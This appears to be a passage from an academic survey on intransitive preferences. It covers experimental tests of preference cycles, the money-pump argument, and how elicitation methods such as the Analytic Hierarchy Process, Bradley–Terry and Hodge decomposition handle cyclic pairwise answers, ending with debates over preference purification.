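People's choices may also form cycles because their preferences change. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who meets his adviser three days a week and each time offers her a choice of two meeting places. She picks the one closer to the room where she has just taught.

| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
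| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

The adviser prefers the alumni center to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop to the alumni center on two out of three. By Tversky's standard, her preferences form a cycle, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

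If the student answers each of the three questions once, each on a day picked at random, she will give all three majority answers with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. She will give all three minority answers, which form the opposite cycle, with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. Her answers will therefore form a cycle a third of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues use a different test, which allows for wavering. Any ranking of X, Y and Z can agree with at most two of the statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". However often a person changes her ranking, it follows that

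P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) + P(Z over X) ≤ 2.

The adviser's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Someone who chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and Z over X 30% of the time fails because her probabilities add up to 2.1, even though her majority choices are transitive.

Tversky's student with the long cycle chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% and E over A 85%. These add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, but with only 20 choices for each pair, chance could easily account for the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed the data, only one of Tversky's eight participants failed the test by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and again only one failed. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

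Passing this test does not prove that someone has transitive preferences. A person who really prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but answers wrongly a third of the time, will produce the same percentages as the adviser. Someone with transitive preferences can also fail. Suppose she always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time on each of the first two pairs and 25% on the third. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25, or 2.15.

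The result therefore depends on assumptions about noise. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person may draw a new ranking for every choice, whereas he and Gutierrez assumed that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions and sometimes makes errors.

### Quick answers that form a cycle

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to tell preferences from noise. Mistakes tend to be slow, because people make most of them on close choices, which take longer. Suppose a woman chooses X more often than Y, and X stays ahead when only her answers within a time limit are counted, whatever the limit. The paper proves that, if she decides faster when her preference is stronger, she must on average prefer X, whatever form the noise takes.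 The proof also covers people whose rankings waver.

They applied this method to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. One person's choices were as follows:

- $400 with a 41% chance over $425 with a 38% chance, 65% of the time
- $425 with a 38% chance over $450 with a 35% chance, 90% of the time
- $450 with a 35% chance over $400 with a 41% chance, 60% of the time

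The response times confirmed all three preferences, so the method counts this as a true cycle. Another participant had similar percentages, but her response times confirmed only two of the three, so her cycle might have been noise.

In one experiment, the method could identify every preference in only 21% of the potential cycles, and an average of 19% of these per person were intransitive. In the other, the figures were 54% and 14%. Many of the intransitive cycles involved a series of small trade-offs that people reversed when they faced the whole change at once, as the car buyer did.

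This is the best evidence that some cycles are more than noise, but it is not conclusive for any one person. The proof applies to a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the second experiment recorded only 20 answers for each pair. Someone who chose one option 60% of the time picked it in 12 of the 20 answers, which could easily happen by chance if they had no preference.

### The money pump

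Even if some people have intransitive preferences, those preferences might still be a mistake. The best-known argument that they are is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a new professor in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

- **Contract A:** full professor, at $5,000
- **Contract B:** associate professor, at $5,500
- **Contract C:** assistant professor, at $6,000

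She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A because it pays much more. The argument has four premises:

1. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. If she prefers one contract to another, she will pay some sum, however small, to exchange them.
3. She accepts any exchange that she prefers to what she has.
4. If her preferences were rational, she would not pay for something she could have kept for free, at least if she knew in advance what offers were coming.

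She starts with contract A, and the dean charges her $20 for each exchange.

| Exchange | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

A common objection is that she would foresee this. If she knows about all three offers, she can reason backward from the last one. She would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting B in the second exchange would leave her with A after paying $60 in total. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first exchange. She has not been exploited, because she has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A.

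Gustafsson accepts this objection but changes the order of the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The professor again starts with A, and the dean tells her what will happen:

1. She can pay $20 now to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, free of charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A, also free.

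She knows that she would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. At the second step she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her first choice is between ending up with B and paying $20 to keep A. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays. She knew from the start that she could keep A for free by refusing all three offers.

The professor might avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse every offer. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, and not on earlier plans. Someone who disagrees with him about plans can escape the argument, but must accept that, to keep A without paying, the professor would have to turn down C at the last step even though she prefers it.

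She could also refuse to pay because she dislikes being exploited. She might say that having A with $20 less is a different outcome when she could have kept A for free, and that she likes this outcome less than B. Gustafsson answers that if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about this one. This last claim is a weak point in the argument, since many people mind paying for what was already theirs, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to.

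Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump argument is also limited to cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't cover someone who finds A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but prefers A to C.

Tversky accepted that a person whose preferences form a cycle could become a money pump, but he doubted that her choices were necessarily irrational. A rule such as the employer's saves effort and may usually give good results, as long as nobody has arranged the options to exploit it, as Tversky did with his gambles. This is a reason to use the rule, but the cycle is still a drawback, which she accepts in return for easier decisions.

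### Cycles that people might defend

Some philosophers and economists defend cycles themselves. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so for her health she prefers the smaller amount in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. She has a better excuse than the employer, because she is right that a single lump makes no difference she can taste. The employer ignores a three-point difference in test scores even though it is some evidence that one candidate is more intelligent.

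Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982, allows cycles for another reason. It assumes that people care about how the result of their choice compares with what they would have received had they chosen differently. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue:

| Ball | Bet A | Bet B | Bet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $0 | $10 | $20 |
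| White | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Blue | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Compared with A, B pays $10 more on red, $10 more on white and $20 less on blue. If a person's regret grows with the square of the amount she misses out on, missing out on $20 is four times as bad as missing out on $10. The one large loss then outweighs the two small gains, so she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A.

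Unlike the employer, she takes every difference into account. A person can choose between options by comparing them one attribute at a time and adding up the differences. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. Here, the three colors act as the attributes, and large differences count for more than in proportion to their size.

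All three bets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so it would be odd to pay for a series of exchanges among them. A defender of regret theory can reply that the chooser's preferences are about choices between two bets, and need not guide her when she knows that the third is also available. If so, the money pump fails, because the dean's offers make all three bets available from the start.

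It is unclear whether people have intransitive preferences. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, several earlier experiments found the cycles predicted by regret theory more often than the opposite cycles, but people with transitive preferences could also produce that pattern by making errors. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that the predicted cycles did not appear in later tests.

A cycle can also arise because a reason applies to only one of the comparisons. Suppose a manager promotes whichever employee is more productive, except that she won't promote anyone over the person who trained them. Cara is more productive than Beth, and Beth is more productive than Ann, but Ann trained Cara. The manager therefore prefers Cara to Beth, Beth to Ann, and Ann to Cara.

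One could say that "promoting Cara over Beth" and "promoting Cara over the woman who trained her" are different outcomes. The manager's choices then form no cycle, because promoting Cara isn't the same option in both comparisons. Gustafsson's principle allows this if it can be rational to care about loyalty. But if promoting the same person is a different outcome when the other candidates differ, the manager's choices between pairs don't reveal whom she would promote if all three applied.

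### How each view explains a cycle

If people construct their preferences, a cycle need not be a mistake. The employer would have had no ranking of the three candidates to report. She would have worked out an answer for each pair from whatever seemed to matter in that pair, and those answers need not form a consistent ranking. The frequency of cycles should also depend on how a researcher presents the options. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found more cycles with pie charts than with numbers, although an error of perception would have the same effect.

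On the discovery view, a cycle is an error that people should correct once they notice it. Tversky cites some evidence that people who learn of their own cycles tend to make their choices transitive. His own participants kept choosing in cycles for five weeks, but he gave them no feedback that might have alerted them. Even if people do correct a cycle, this does not prove that they had a ranking all along. The employer could make her preferences transitive by reversing any one of her three choices, and if she picked one only to be consistent, she would be creating a ranking.

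If people lack preferences between some options, forcing them to choose between those options may produce a cycle. Suppose the woman comparing law at $90,000 with teaching at $60,000 could also become a nurse for $75,000, and rates nursing 6 out of 10 for meaning. She values a point of meaning at somewhere between $5,000 and $10,000 a year, so she has no settled preference between any two of the careers. If she has money on her mind and uses the lower figure, she will choose law over nursing and nursing over teaching. If she later uses the higher figure, she will choose teaching over law. Her choices form a cycle, although she never had three conflicting preferences.

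Tversky's participants had to choose one gamble every time. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. If people could also say that they can't decide, cycles that come from gaps in their preferences should become rarer, but someone who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should still choose in cycles.

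## How elicitation methods handle cycles in pairwise answers

A decision aid has to recommend something even when a user's answers form a cycle. Some aids omit the question that would reveal the cycle. Others measure the inconsistency, average over it, reverse the answers that cause it, or prompt the user to reconsider. A few leave the cycle in the result.

One set of answers is enough to compare most of these methods. Suppose the flat-hunter is choosing among three flats that are alike except that A has a short commute, B has a low rent and C has a garden. Over several weeks, a researcher asks her about each pair 20 times. She chooses:

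- A over B 14 times, which is 4 more than an even split
- B over C 13 times, which is 3 more
- C over A 11 times, which is 1 more

Her majority choices form a cycle, but she may not have cyclic preferences. The three proportions add up to 1.9, below the limit of 2 in Regenwetter and colleagues' test, so her ranking may change from day to day. An aid that produces a single ranking must still derive one from these answers.

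### Preventing a cycle from appearing

Because PAPRIKA infers some answers by transitivity, it can't record a cycle that depends on a question it skipped. The table shows what happens if such a method asks the flat-hunter only two questions and she gives her majority answer to each.

| Questions | Her answers | What the method infers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? B or C? | A, then B | A over C | A, B, C |
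| B or C? C or A? | B, then C | B over A | B, C, A |
| C or A? A or B? | C, then A | C over B | C, A, B |

Each flat comes first in one of the rankings. The method has removed the cycle, but the ranking now depends on which questions it asks first. The flat-hunter can't tell, because she sees only a consistent ranking. PAPRIKA chooses its questions to save time, and that choice could determine which flat it recommends to her.

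1000minds suggests that users check their answers by answering some or all of the questions again. This can catch slips, but it won't expose a cycle if the software never asked the question that would complete it. To find cycles, a designer would have to include some of the skipped questions. For example, after the flat-hunter chose A over B and B over C, the aid would also ask her to choose between A and C. It should also repeat some earlier questions to see how often she contradicts herself by accident. If she contradicts the inferred answers more often than her own earlier ones, some of the inferences are probably wrong.

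Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) ran a similar test on rankings, which also rule out cycles, in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*. In a survey of 2,837 people, some chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for the US House of Representatives, while others ranked sets of four or six. Later, everyone chose between two candidates they had already seen. About 13% of those who had chosen between pairs contradicted their earlier answer, compared with about 22% of those who had ranked candidates.

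The nine-percentage-point difference is inconsistency that the rankings had hidden. Some of it may come from the effort of ranking several candidates, so it isn't a count of cycles. When Robinson and colleagues left out everyone who had failed this test or a similar one, their estimates of voters' average preferences hardly changed. That is reassuring for a pollster, but it doesn't help someone who wants advice about her own choice.

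### Measuring inconsistency

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty proposed in 1977, people rate how many times better one option is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (absolutely preferable). If each option has a weight w, the rating for A over B should be w(A)/w(B). Someone who rates A twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, should therefore rate A six times as good as C.

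People rarely manage this. With four options, only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible sets of answers on Saaty's scale are fully consistent, according to Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. The method therefore has to find weights that fit inconsistent answers as well as possible. It puts the ratios in a square table, or matrix, M, and solves

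Mw = λw

for the largest possible λ, which mathematicians call the principal eigenvalue, λmax. The list of weights w that goes with it is the principal eigenvector.

Each ratio in A's row, multiplied by the other option's weight, gives an estimate of A's weight. If A is twice as good as B and B's weight is 0.3, for instance, A's weight should be 0.6. With n options there are n such estimates, counting A's comparison with itself. When the answers are consistent, the estimates all agree and add up to n times A's weight, so λmax equals n. Inconsistent answers make λmax larger than n, and Saaty used the excess to define a consistency index and a consistency ratio:

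CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

The random index (RI) is the average CI of randomly generated answers, and it is 0.58 for three options. Saaty accepted a CI/RI ratio of up to 0.1 and recommended that people with a higher ratio repeat their comparisons. He had first applied the 0.1 limit to the CI itself, and Obata and Shiraishi note that the limit had no theoretical basis.

With three options, λmax = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of (A/B × B/C) ÷ A/C. The table shows λmax for two sets of answers.

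| Answers | Transitive? | λmax | CI | CR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B = 1.2, B/C = 1.2, C/A = 1.2 | No | 3.033 | 0.017 | 0.03 | Passes |
| A/B = 9, B/C = 9, A/C = 9 | Yes | 3.561 | 0.280 | 0.48 | Fails |

The first set is a cycle, but it passes easily. The method gives all three options the same weight, which implies that the person is indifferent, even though she expressed a preference in every comparison. The second set ranks the options clearly, but it fails. The first two answers imply that A is 81 times as good as C, and the scale stops at 9, so no answer about A and C could have passed.

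*An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) distinguishes ordinal consistency, which requires preferences among every three options to be transitive, from cardinal consistency, which requires the ratios to multiply correctly. The consistency ratio measures only departures from cardinal consistency, so it doesn't test transitivity.

A cycle can pass even when answers are restricted to Saaty's scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals, which excludes ratios like 1.2. The mildest cycle among three options on this scale has ratios of 2. It fails with a CR of 0.43 when those are the only options, but it can pass when there are more. Suppose someone gives those answers about three flats, and rates each of them 9 times as good as two other flats, which she considers equal. Her CR is 0.07, so her answers pass.

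Koczkodaj and Szwarc (2013), in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that an error of any size can pass the consistency test if there are enough options. They consider someone who rates every pair as equal, except that she rates the first option x times as good as the last. With n options, her consistency index (CI) is at most x/n², so for any x it approaches zero as n grows. If x is 6, her consistency ratio (CR) is 0.32 with three options but 0.07 with six. Her answers are intransitive in both cases, because she considers the first and last options equal to everything in between but not to each other.

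Koczkodaj and Szwarc propose another index, which scores a set of answers by its most inconsistent group of three options. Obata and Shiraishi argue that an index should equal the average of its values when each option is left out in turn, and they identify one that does this by averaging over all groups of three. Both indices deal with the problem of size, but neither tests transitivity. They score each group by how far (A/B × B/C) ÷ A/C is from 1. That quantity is about 1.7 for the mild cycle and 9 for the transitive answers, so the cycle still looks more consistent.

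An elicitation aid can check the answers for cycles. If every pair has an answer and there are no ties, it only needs to check groups of three options, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves.

### Averaging a cycle away

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive score s and assumes that

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

This is the random utility model again, with s equal to e^v. Researchers choose the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If they have asked about every pair equally often, the scores depend only on the total number of times the person chose each option. The flat-hunter chose A 23 times, B 19 times and C 18 times, which gives scores of about 1.40, 1.07 and 1.00.

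The totals don't record which flat she rejected each time. The table compares her with a second woman who chose each flat equally often in total but whose choices form no cycle.

| Choices out of 20 | Flat-hunter | Second woman | Model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 11 | 11.3 |
| B over C | 13 | 10 | 10.3 |
| A over C | 9 | 12 | 11.7 |

The model fits the second woman's choices almost perfectly. It predicts that the flat-hunter prefers A to C, although she chose C more often. If she has a fixed value for each flat and her cycle is noise, this is a sensible correction. If the cycle is real, the scores omit it, and a researcher could find it only by comparing the model's predictions with her original choices.

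### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) describes a way to score options without discarding the cycle. It splits the answers into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't, an operation known as a Hodge decomposition. When there is an answer for every pair, each option's score is the sum of its leads over the others, divided by the number of options. The flat-hunter prefers A to B by 4 and C to A by 1, so the scores are

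A: (4 − 1) / 3 = 1

B: (−4 + 3) / 3 = −1/3

C: (−3 + 1) / 3 = −2/3.

The ranking is A, B, C, the same as under Bradley–Terry. Subtracting the scores' prediction for each answer from the answer itself shows how much the scores leave unexplained.

| Answer | Strength | Difference in scores | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −5/3 | 8/3 |

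The unexplained part is a pure cycle, in which each flat beats the next by 8/3. The squared strengths of her answers add up to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and the squares of the cyclic part add up to about 21.3. The cycle therefore accounts for about 82% of the total, and the ranking for only 18%. If an aid reported this figure beside the ranking, she would have good reason not to rely on the ranking.

If a researcher hasn't asked about every pair, the decomposition can have a third part, which the paper calls harmonic. It contains longer cycles that don't break down into cycles of three because some comparisons are missing.

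*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. The cyclic part can be large. If the flat-hunter had preferred A to C by 1, instead of C to A, her answers would have been transitive, but 46% of their squared strength would still have been cyclic. With three options, there must be a cycle if the cyclic share is above two thirds, and there can't be one if it is below one third. Between those values, the answers may or may not contain a cycle.

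### Reversing the fewest or weakest answers

Another approach treats some answers as errors and reverses them. In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. This doesn't give the flat-hunter a single ranking, because three different rankings each contradict one of her majority choices. John Kemeny's rule, which he proposed for combining the rankings of several people, also accounts for how strong each majority is.

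| Ranking | Choice it reverses | Strength of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 3 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 4 |

Reversing her weakest choice gives A, B, C.

Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed a similar procedure for patients with cancer of the larynx. The patients had to choose between surgery and radiotherapy, and the researchers had them compare imaginary outcomes in which they lived longer but spoke less well, or the reverse. The procedure works as follows:

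1. Ask each question an odd number of times, usually three or five.
2. Accept every answer that the patient gave each time, along with whatever follows from those answers by transitivity.
3. Add the strongest majority answer that is still unsettled, along with whatever follows from it, and repeat until nothing is left.

The procedure reverses a weak answer whenever stronger ones imply the opposite. Eight patients answered the questions repeatedly, and three gave intransitive answers. Maas and colleagues considered one of these three patients' answers too inconsistent to repair. For another patient, whose answers formed cycles among 12 outcomes, they obtained a ranking by reversing four majority answers.

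Reversing the fewest answers and reversing the weakest can produce different rankings. Suppose a patient always chooses X over Y, X over Z, Y over Z and Z over W, but chooses W over X and W over Y only two times out of three each. Slater's rule reverses only Z over W and puts W first, although she never wavered on that choice. Maas and colleagues' procedure reverses the two uncertain choices and puts W last. That ranking is easier to defend if people are more likely to waver when they are making a mistake.

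But giving priority to the strongest answer can produce an odd result. Maas and colleagues describe a case with 100 firmly ranked options and one more, W. When each comparison with W is repeated 11 times, the person chooses W over the top option seven times, but chooses each of the other 99 over W six times. Their procedure ranks W first because one 7–4 majority overrides 99 majorities of 6–5. They acknowledge that ranking W last would be more plausible, but expect such cases to be rare.

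The procedure assumes that the patient has a true ranking without cycles. If the answers she never varied form a cycle, the procedure stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend considering whether her preferences really are intransitive. Every person in their computer simulations had a fixed value for each option, so these simulations, like those of even swaps, can't show whether real patients have a ranking to recover.

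In an example from Koczkodaj and Szwarc, three people estimate the relative lengths of three bars. One says that A is three times as long as B, another that B is twice as long as C, and the third that A is five times as long as C. The first two estimates imply that A is six times as long as C, so at least one of the three must be wrong. We can't tell which from the estimates alone, but we could find out by measuring the bars. We can't measure the flat-hunter's preferences in this way, but a researcher could show her the cycle and ask which of her answers, if any, was a mistake.

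### Asking people to reconsider

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices between gambles to follow. Anyone who adopted a rule agreed to let it choose for them in some cases. Under transitivity, if a student chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her. Of the participants, 83% adopted transitivity. Only 11% adopted its opposite, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must take C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rule to find out whether people would agree to any rule they were offered.

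The participants then made their own choices, and 43% of those who had adopted transitivity violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each contradiction and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

| Response to a violation | Transitivity (41 violations) | Opposite rule (22 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
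| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the contradiction | 17% | 23% |
| Made some other change | 12% | 27% |

None of the people followed the opposite rule, as they should have if they were obeying a rule only because they had agreed to it. This is good evidence that they saw many of their intransitive choices as mistakes, though there were few violations.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data on six rules. They found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit the standard rule than its opposite for only two of the six, including transitivity. They also point out that one gamble was clearly the best in two of the three tests of transitivity. Violations in those tests were probably due to inattention, which people can easily recognize as a mistake. Such tests provide little evidence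 about cycles like the flat-hunter's, in which each option has a real advantage.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people that tested only the other rule, under which someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of this rule, compared with 7% of their violations of the opposite rule. Nobody has yet repeated the transitivity result in this way.

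Other evidence suggests that people sometimes change their choices to follow a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment with 500 people on the independence axiom, which is harder to understand than transitivity. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom after 31% of violations, and they did so equally often to fit its opposite. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched all of them to match it. Someone who does this may be using the rule to settle a question on which they had no preference, rather than correcting an error.

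In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the survey told the student that the researchers couldn't work out how to rank the options and asked if the student would like to rank them. Students who came to both sessions agreed in 73% of these cases. Their choices contained 38.1% of the possible cycles at the start and 5.3% by the end of the second session.

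Much of this fall was automatic, because the researchers changed each student's earlier choices to match her new ranking, whereas Robinson and colleagues asked about the pairs again. How students chose when they returned is a better sign of whether they had changed. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. Most students were then choosing between different sums of money, so they weren't simply going back to their old answers, but most hadn't learned to choose transitively either.

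If reconsidering reveals a settled preference, a student's revised choices should agree across the two sessions more often than her original ones. Agreement did rise, but only slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2% for choices of all kinds.

Benjamin and colleagues asked the students why they had revised choices that varied with how the survey described an investment, but not why they had revised cycles. In 46% of cases, students said that they had made a mistake at first. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for consistency, arguing that the second group had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second answer means that the questions changed the students' preferences.

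Students who refused to rank the options in a cycle said 46% of the time that they didn't know which they preferred, and only 15% of the time that the options were equally good. We would expect these answers from people with incomplete preferences. Before making any choices, more than half of the students had said they could imagine preferring one pile of prizes to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

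Researchers could test more directly whether people correct errors or yield to suggestions. They could tell some people in the flat-hunter's position that choosing C over A conflicts with their other two answers, and tell others that choosing A over B does. Both statements are true, since any one answer in a cycle conflicts with the other two. If people recognize a particular answer as a mistake, both groups should mostly reverse the same one. If each group instead reverses the answer it was told about, the resulting ranking depends on which answer the researchers chose to mention.

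### Leaving the cycle in the result

An aid can also report a partial order, which leaves some options unranked against each other. Maas and colleagues note that options in cycles form groups, and that majority choices between any two groups all go the same way. If the flat-hunter always preferred A, B and C to two damp basements, an aid could rank the three flats above the basements without ranking the three against each other. Some recent methods for training AI language models also allow for cycles. These general preference models predict directly which of two responses people will prefer, instead of giving each response a single score as Bradley–Terry does, so they can represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. When no response beats all the others, developers can aim for a mixture of responses that no single response beats on average. For the three flats, this mixture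 picks A with probability 3/8, B with probability 1/8 and C with probability 1/2. C is the most likely pick, although it comes last in the ranking A, B, C, because a mixture that picked A much more often would lose to C. A developer can use such a mixture because a model gives many responses, but someone who will rent only one flat would be choosing it at random.

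## Which answer should count when elicited preferences conflict

An adviser who has to act on someone's conflicting answers must choose which one to follow. Suppose the woman who chose gamble A over gamble B, but put a higher price on B, asks a broker to pick one for her. Neither the choice question nor the pricing question misdescribed the gambles or pushed her toward an answer.

Governments can face the same difficulty. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the sellers' median value was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this result doesn't show whether $7.12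 is too high or $3.12 is too low. If residents' median values for a park were the same two amounts, and protecting it cost $5 per resident, the government's decision would depend on which question it asked.

Economists and philosophers have proposed four ways to handle conflicting answers. An adviser can try to remove the bias from people's answers, act only on rankings that every elicitation method supports, favor answers that people reached in a good way, or stop ranking outcomes and protect people's freedom to choose.

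### Removing the bias

Preference purification, a term that Infante and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means working out what someone would have chosen if they had made no mistakes, and acting on that. It is easiest to defend when the mistake is obvious. In some energy markets, for example, competing firms sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would conclude that these customers prefer to pay more.

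Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, tried to separate people's risk preferences from the effect of how the choices were presented. They showed 550 people lists of seven choices, mostly between a fixed gamble and a sure sum that got smaller from row to row. One gamble paid $100 with a 10% chance and $50 otherwise, or $55 on average, and the sure sums fell from $57 to $53.60.

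People tend to switch from the sure sum to the gamble near the middle of such a list. This is a form of the compromise effect, a bias toward middle options. The researchers therefore made five versions of each list, with the same first and last rows but different sums in between. Someone drawn to the middle seemed to like risk when the middle sum was above $55 and to dislike it when that sum was below $55.

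Estimates that ignored this bias were unreliable. Loss aversion, measured here by how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, came out at 1.06 in one version and 1.75 in another. Beauchamp and colleagues then added a term for the position of each row. In their model, a person takes the sure sum in row i if

[u(sure sum) − u(gamble)] / σ + cᵢ > ε,

where σ determines how much the difference in utility matters, cᵢ is the effect of the row's position, and ε is a random disturbance. In the upper rows c is positive, which favors the sure sum, and in the lower rows it is negative, which favors the gamble. Together these terms draw the switch toward the middle. With them included, the estimates of loss aversion were similar in all five versions, and the estimate for everyone together was 1.31. The bias was large. In the first and last rows, it had the same effect as changing the gamble's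 value by about 17% to 23%.

This is a favorable case for purification, because the researchers could vary the bias and check whether their estimates changed. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) say they are estimating "deep" preferences in the working paper version of *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters*. But stable estimates don't show that people have such preferences. The model requires the seven position effects to add up to zero, which assumes that the list does not, on balance, favor either gambles or sure sums. If lists made people more cautious than other methods do, the model would treat the extra caution as part of what they want. The estimates could also match across lists and still differ from estimates based on prices.

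To purify a preference reversal, the broker must decide which answer to correct. Scale compatibility suggests the woman overpriced B, and correcting for this would leave A ahead. But the prominence effect suggests she may have given too much weight to the chance of winning when she chose, and correcting for that could put B ahead.

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a general method for correcting conflicting answers. They imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's distorted probabilities with the real ones and removes her loss aversion. The resulting ranking satisfies expected utility theory. The method works only if that theory is the right standard for the patient, and she might not accept it.

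### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification works only if a person still has consistent preferences once her errors are removed, and that economists have given no good reason to expect this. They say purification treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, though they don't suggest that anyone believes this literally.

They imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no error by taking the one in front. In that case, correcting Joe's errors would not stop the position of the food from affecting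 his choice. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking to be consistent, but there would be little reason to think Joe shared it.

In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recounts a related criticism that Kahneman made of Plott's discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and studying this error helps explain how they judge distances accurately at other times. Kahneman thought it was bad psychology to explain only the errors and take accuracy for granted. Economists do something similar if they use psychology to explain inconsistent choices but assume consistent ones need no explanation.

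Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these facts about Joe himself as evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets depend on where he is. He regrets eating the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. Anyone who counts only his regret at the mirror has already decided which preference is his true one.

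Hausman's reply is convincing when there is plenty of other evidence about what someone wants. If Joe had asked a doctor for a diet and complained about his weakness for cake even while standing at the counter, we could reasonably conclude that he wants the fruit. But few people have long-standing aims that favor a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90. Infante and colleagues cite preference reversals as a conflict in which neither method is obviously biased.

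One could also avoid the inner agent by defining purified preferences as the consistent set closest to someone's existing preferences. But the woman could become consistent by changing either her choice or her prices, and it isn't clear which change would be smaller.

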